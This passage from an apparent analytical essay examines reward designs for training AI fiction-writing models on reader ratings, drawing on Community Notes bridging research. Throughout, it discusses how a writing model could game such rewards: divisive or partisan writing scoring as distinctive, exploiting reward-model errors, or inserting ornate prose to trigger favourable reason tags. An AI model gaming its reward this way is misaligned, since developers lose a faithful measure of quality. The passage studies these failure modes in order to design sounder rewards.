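Errors of this size seem likely if the designer infers politics from past ratings. In the early Twitter data, the median rater had rated only eight notes, and Wojcik and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten ratings because the estimates were so noisy. A questionnaire would be more accurate, but many people belong to neither side, or agree with one side about immigration and the other about guns.

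### Gore and a second axis

The adjustment also fails when readers divide over something the designer didn't measure. A horror story that relies on dismemberment might get a 10 from readers who enjoy gore and a 4 from squeamish readers, whatever their politics. Removing the political part of the disagreement changes nothing, so the story scores 7 + 3w, the same as the distinctive one. A designer could measure squeamishness and remove its effect too, but a model still rewarded for division could switch to religion, animal cruelty or sex.

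Andreou and Sirivianos show how a real system can miss a divide. They added a second dimension of viewpoint to the Community Notes model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings. The first dimension corresponds roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, mainly because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest out on it, but they had no direct measure of anyone's trust.

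The second line captures a real pattern in people's ratings. Adding it reduced the error in predicting ratings that the model hadn't seen by 6%, while a third line reduced it by only 0.3%. When the researchers estimated people's positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, a second rater dimension still helped predict how those people would rate notes on the two subjects.

The publication rates suggest that this divide matters. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. With only one line, the model records the second group as mildly political and less helpful than average, and doesn't capture that people at one end of the second line found them helpful.

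These notes would stay unpublished under the current rule even if the model included the second line, because their intercepts would still be low. With the adapted reward, though, omitting a line would let divisive writing score well. A story that flatters people who distrust doctors might divide readers on the second line while leaving the political sides equally split. The reward would then count the whole division as a sign of distinctive quality.

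A designer could look for such lines in the ratings instead of guessing at them, but would need to check each one on ratings held back from the model. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the model still divided the variation about equally between two lines, although neither line helped it predict anything.

### When taste is the main divide

Lines learned from the ratings create a worse problem for fiction. The line Community Notes learns is political because its notes are mostly about contested claims. Its method was adapted from recommendation systems, which use the same calculation to predict which films a person will like. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains that the lines in such systems might stand for depth of character development or quirkiness, or might have no clear meaning. Its illustration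 has one line from serious to escapist and another from female-oriented to male-oriented.

In a large collection of short-story ratings, the strongest division among raters might therefore be over taste. If the designer assumed this division was political and removed it, the safeguard would reward partisan work over distinctive work. The distinctive story would lose all of its spread and score 7, while the partisan piece would keep its SD of 3 and score 7 + 3w.

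Removing more lines doesn't solve this, because each one may remove differences in taste as well as politics. Chuai and colleagues used 200 lines without penalties for a different purpose, and their model reproduced nearly all of the ratings it had learned from. If a designer removed everything such a model could explain, much of the remaining disagreement would come from careless or inconsistent raters.

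The designer could instead define the political divide in advance by asking readers about political statements as well as stories, so that a divide over taste isn't mistaken for a political one. But somebody would have to decide which divides count as political, which won't always be obvious. A novel about a strike, for example, may divide readers by class, politics and taste at once.

### Scoring only the admirers

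Another approach is to ignore the people who dislike a work, for example by rewarding the average of the top half of its ratings. The competent story would then score 7, the offensive piece 9, and the distinctive story and the partisan piece 10 each.

Basing the reward on the top half of ratings removes the incentive to anger detractors, since a 1 and a 4 in the bottom half count the same. But it also removes the penalty for angering them, so the offensive piece now beats the competent story, which it didn't when the reward was the average rating. The partisan piece still ties the distinctive one. Counting a smaller share of top ratings gives careless ratings more influence. With ten readers and a reward based on the top tenth, one accidental 10 earns a perfect score.

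Combining this rule with bridging works better. With 20 readers, ten from each political side, the designer averages the top five ratings from each side and uses the lower of the two averages. The distinctive story has five admirers on each side and scores 10, while the partisan piece has admirers on only one side and scores 4. This version also handles mistakes about readers' politics fairly well. If the designer misclassifies one of the ten readers from each side, the partisan piece's score rises only to 5.2.

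The combined rule is harsher than subtracting the political part on work whose admirers lean one way. If three quarters of one side and one quarter of the other like the distinctive story, as in the earlier example, it scores only 7 and ties the competent story. Subtracting the political part left it at 9.6 when w was 1. The offensive piece still scores 9 if it amuses half of each side. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that bridging the political divide can't filter out a prejudice that both sides share, and they suggest that designers may need extra constraints. The admirer-only rules are inferences from this arithmetic and have no experimental support.

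### A separate limit on offence

One such constraint is to ask readers whether a work offended them, separately from how good they thought it was, and to reject anything that offends more than a set share. Suppose the limit is 30%. If the 50% of readers who gave the offensive piece a 1 all felt insulted, it fails. The competent and distinctive stories pass. The political monologue might pass or fail, because opponents can disagree with it without taking offence.

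The Twitter audit's simulation used a related safeguard, a tie-breaking rule, but tested it on tweets rather than fiction. Ovadya and Thorburn also suggest software that estimates how dehumanising or contemptuous a text is. But the toxicity checks in the joke study disagreed widely, so a limit based on such software would depend partly on which program the developer chose.

*Lolita* would probably fail any limit strict enough to be useful. A limit high enough to admit it would let almost everything through.

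A designer could waive the limit for works that readers admire despite being offended, for example when at least a third of the offended readers rate the work 8 or higher. Suppose *Lolita* appals all ten members of a panel, but six of them rate it 9. The exception would admit it. The offensive piece would still be rejected, because all five readers it insults give it a 1. Like bridging, this exception relies on approval from the people least likely to give it.

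The exception is also only an inference, with obvious weaknesses. A reader may tick the box for offence because the subject is terrible, without feeling the book did anything wrong. Another may report offence at an insult to someone else while secretly enjoying it. A panel of ten will often contain too few offended readers to calculate anything, so one or two people could decide whether a disturbing story passes.

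### Ratings after a second reading

Asking the same readers to rate a story again after a second reading should help expose a gimmick. The detective story with its paragraphs in reverse order first gets five 10s and five 2s, so at w = 0.5 it scores 8, the same as the shed story. On the second reading, its admirers already know the trick and might lower their ratings to 6. If the other five readers still give it a 2, the mean falls to 4, the SD to 2 and the score to 5. If the shed story's admirers still give it a 10, its score stays at 8.

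Asking readers to rate a work again days later is the only safeguard discussed here that measures whether they value it on reflection, which is part of distinctive quality. It does little about partisan work, because someone who agreed with a partisan monologue on Monday will probably still agree with it on Friday. It might also be unfair to comedy, since good and bad jokes both lose their surprise.

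The Community Notes data show that early approval can fade, but they aren't evidence about second readings, because the later ratings came mostly from other people. Many of those ratings also arrived after X had displayed the note. Chuai and colleagues' results suggest hiding a story's current score from its readers as a precaution. Otherwise, a second rating may partly reflect how readers feel about the story's success.

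The main drawback of second readings is the time they take. If 20 people each spend 20 minutes on a story, one reading takes nearly seven hours in total, and a second doubles that. Two readings of 1,000 stories would take more than 13,000 hours. A developer could collect second ratings for a small sample and train a reward model to predict the rest, but the writing model could then learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

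Rereading also has to be compulsory, because most readers who choose to return will be admirers. The shed story would score 10 if only its five admirers returned, and so would the reversed detective story if its less impressed readers stayed away.

Reading one story carefully twice won't show that the model uses the same device in every story. To catch this repetition, a developer would need a separate test in which people read perhaps 20 stories by the same model and rate the last few. This would take even longer than rereading.

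### Asking readers for their reasons

Readers can also say why they gave a rating. Wojcik and colleagues describe an optional multiple-choice question about these reasons in the original Community Notes form, and Andreou and Sirivianos mention that the current system filters notes partly by such reason tags. Neither paper measures how much the reasons improve the results, and using them to score fiction would be an extrapolation from fact-checking.

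Asking raters to choose a reason for each rating would separate many cases that ratings alone can't. Someone who gives the shed story a 4 might choose "slow", while someone who gives the monologue a 4 might choose "I disagree with its politics". A designer could then drop every rating with a political reason and calculate the reward from the rest.

But people don't always recognise or admit their reasons. Suppose two of the monologue's five fans say they agree with it, while the other three praise its energy. Three of its opponents say they disagree, and the other two call it preachy, which is a fair complaint about the writing. The filter removes the five ratings based on agreement or disagreement, half of the total, and leaves three 10s and two 4s, with a mean of 7.6 and an SD of 2.9. This makes the result worse, because at w = 1 the monologue now scores 10.5, ahead of the distinctive story's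 10.

A rule that rejects a whole work when half of its readers give political reasons for their reactions would reject this monologue. It would also reject a political novel whose sentences people love even though they argue about its ideas.

Raters may also adapt to the form. Bertani and colleagues suggest that Community Notes contributors might have rated more notes "not helpful" partly because they need a good record as raters before they can write notes, and pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking a note's sources. Paid fiction readers could similarly learn to choose "striking imagery" if they find that it never leads to a follow-up question.

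The writing model can also learn from the reasons readers give. If "striking imagery" counts toward the reward, training will favour whatever makes readers choose that phrase, and a few lines of ornate prose in the middle of a partisan speech might be enough. A developer could avoid this by leaving the reasons out of the reward and using them only to inspect a sample of high-scoring stories. If readers mostly praised the politics, the developer would know to change the reward before training further.
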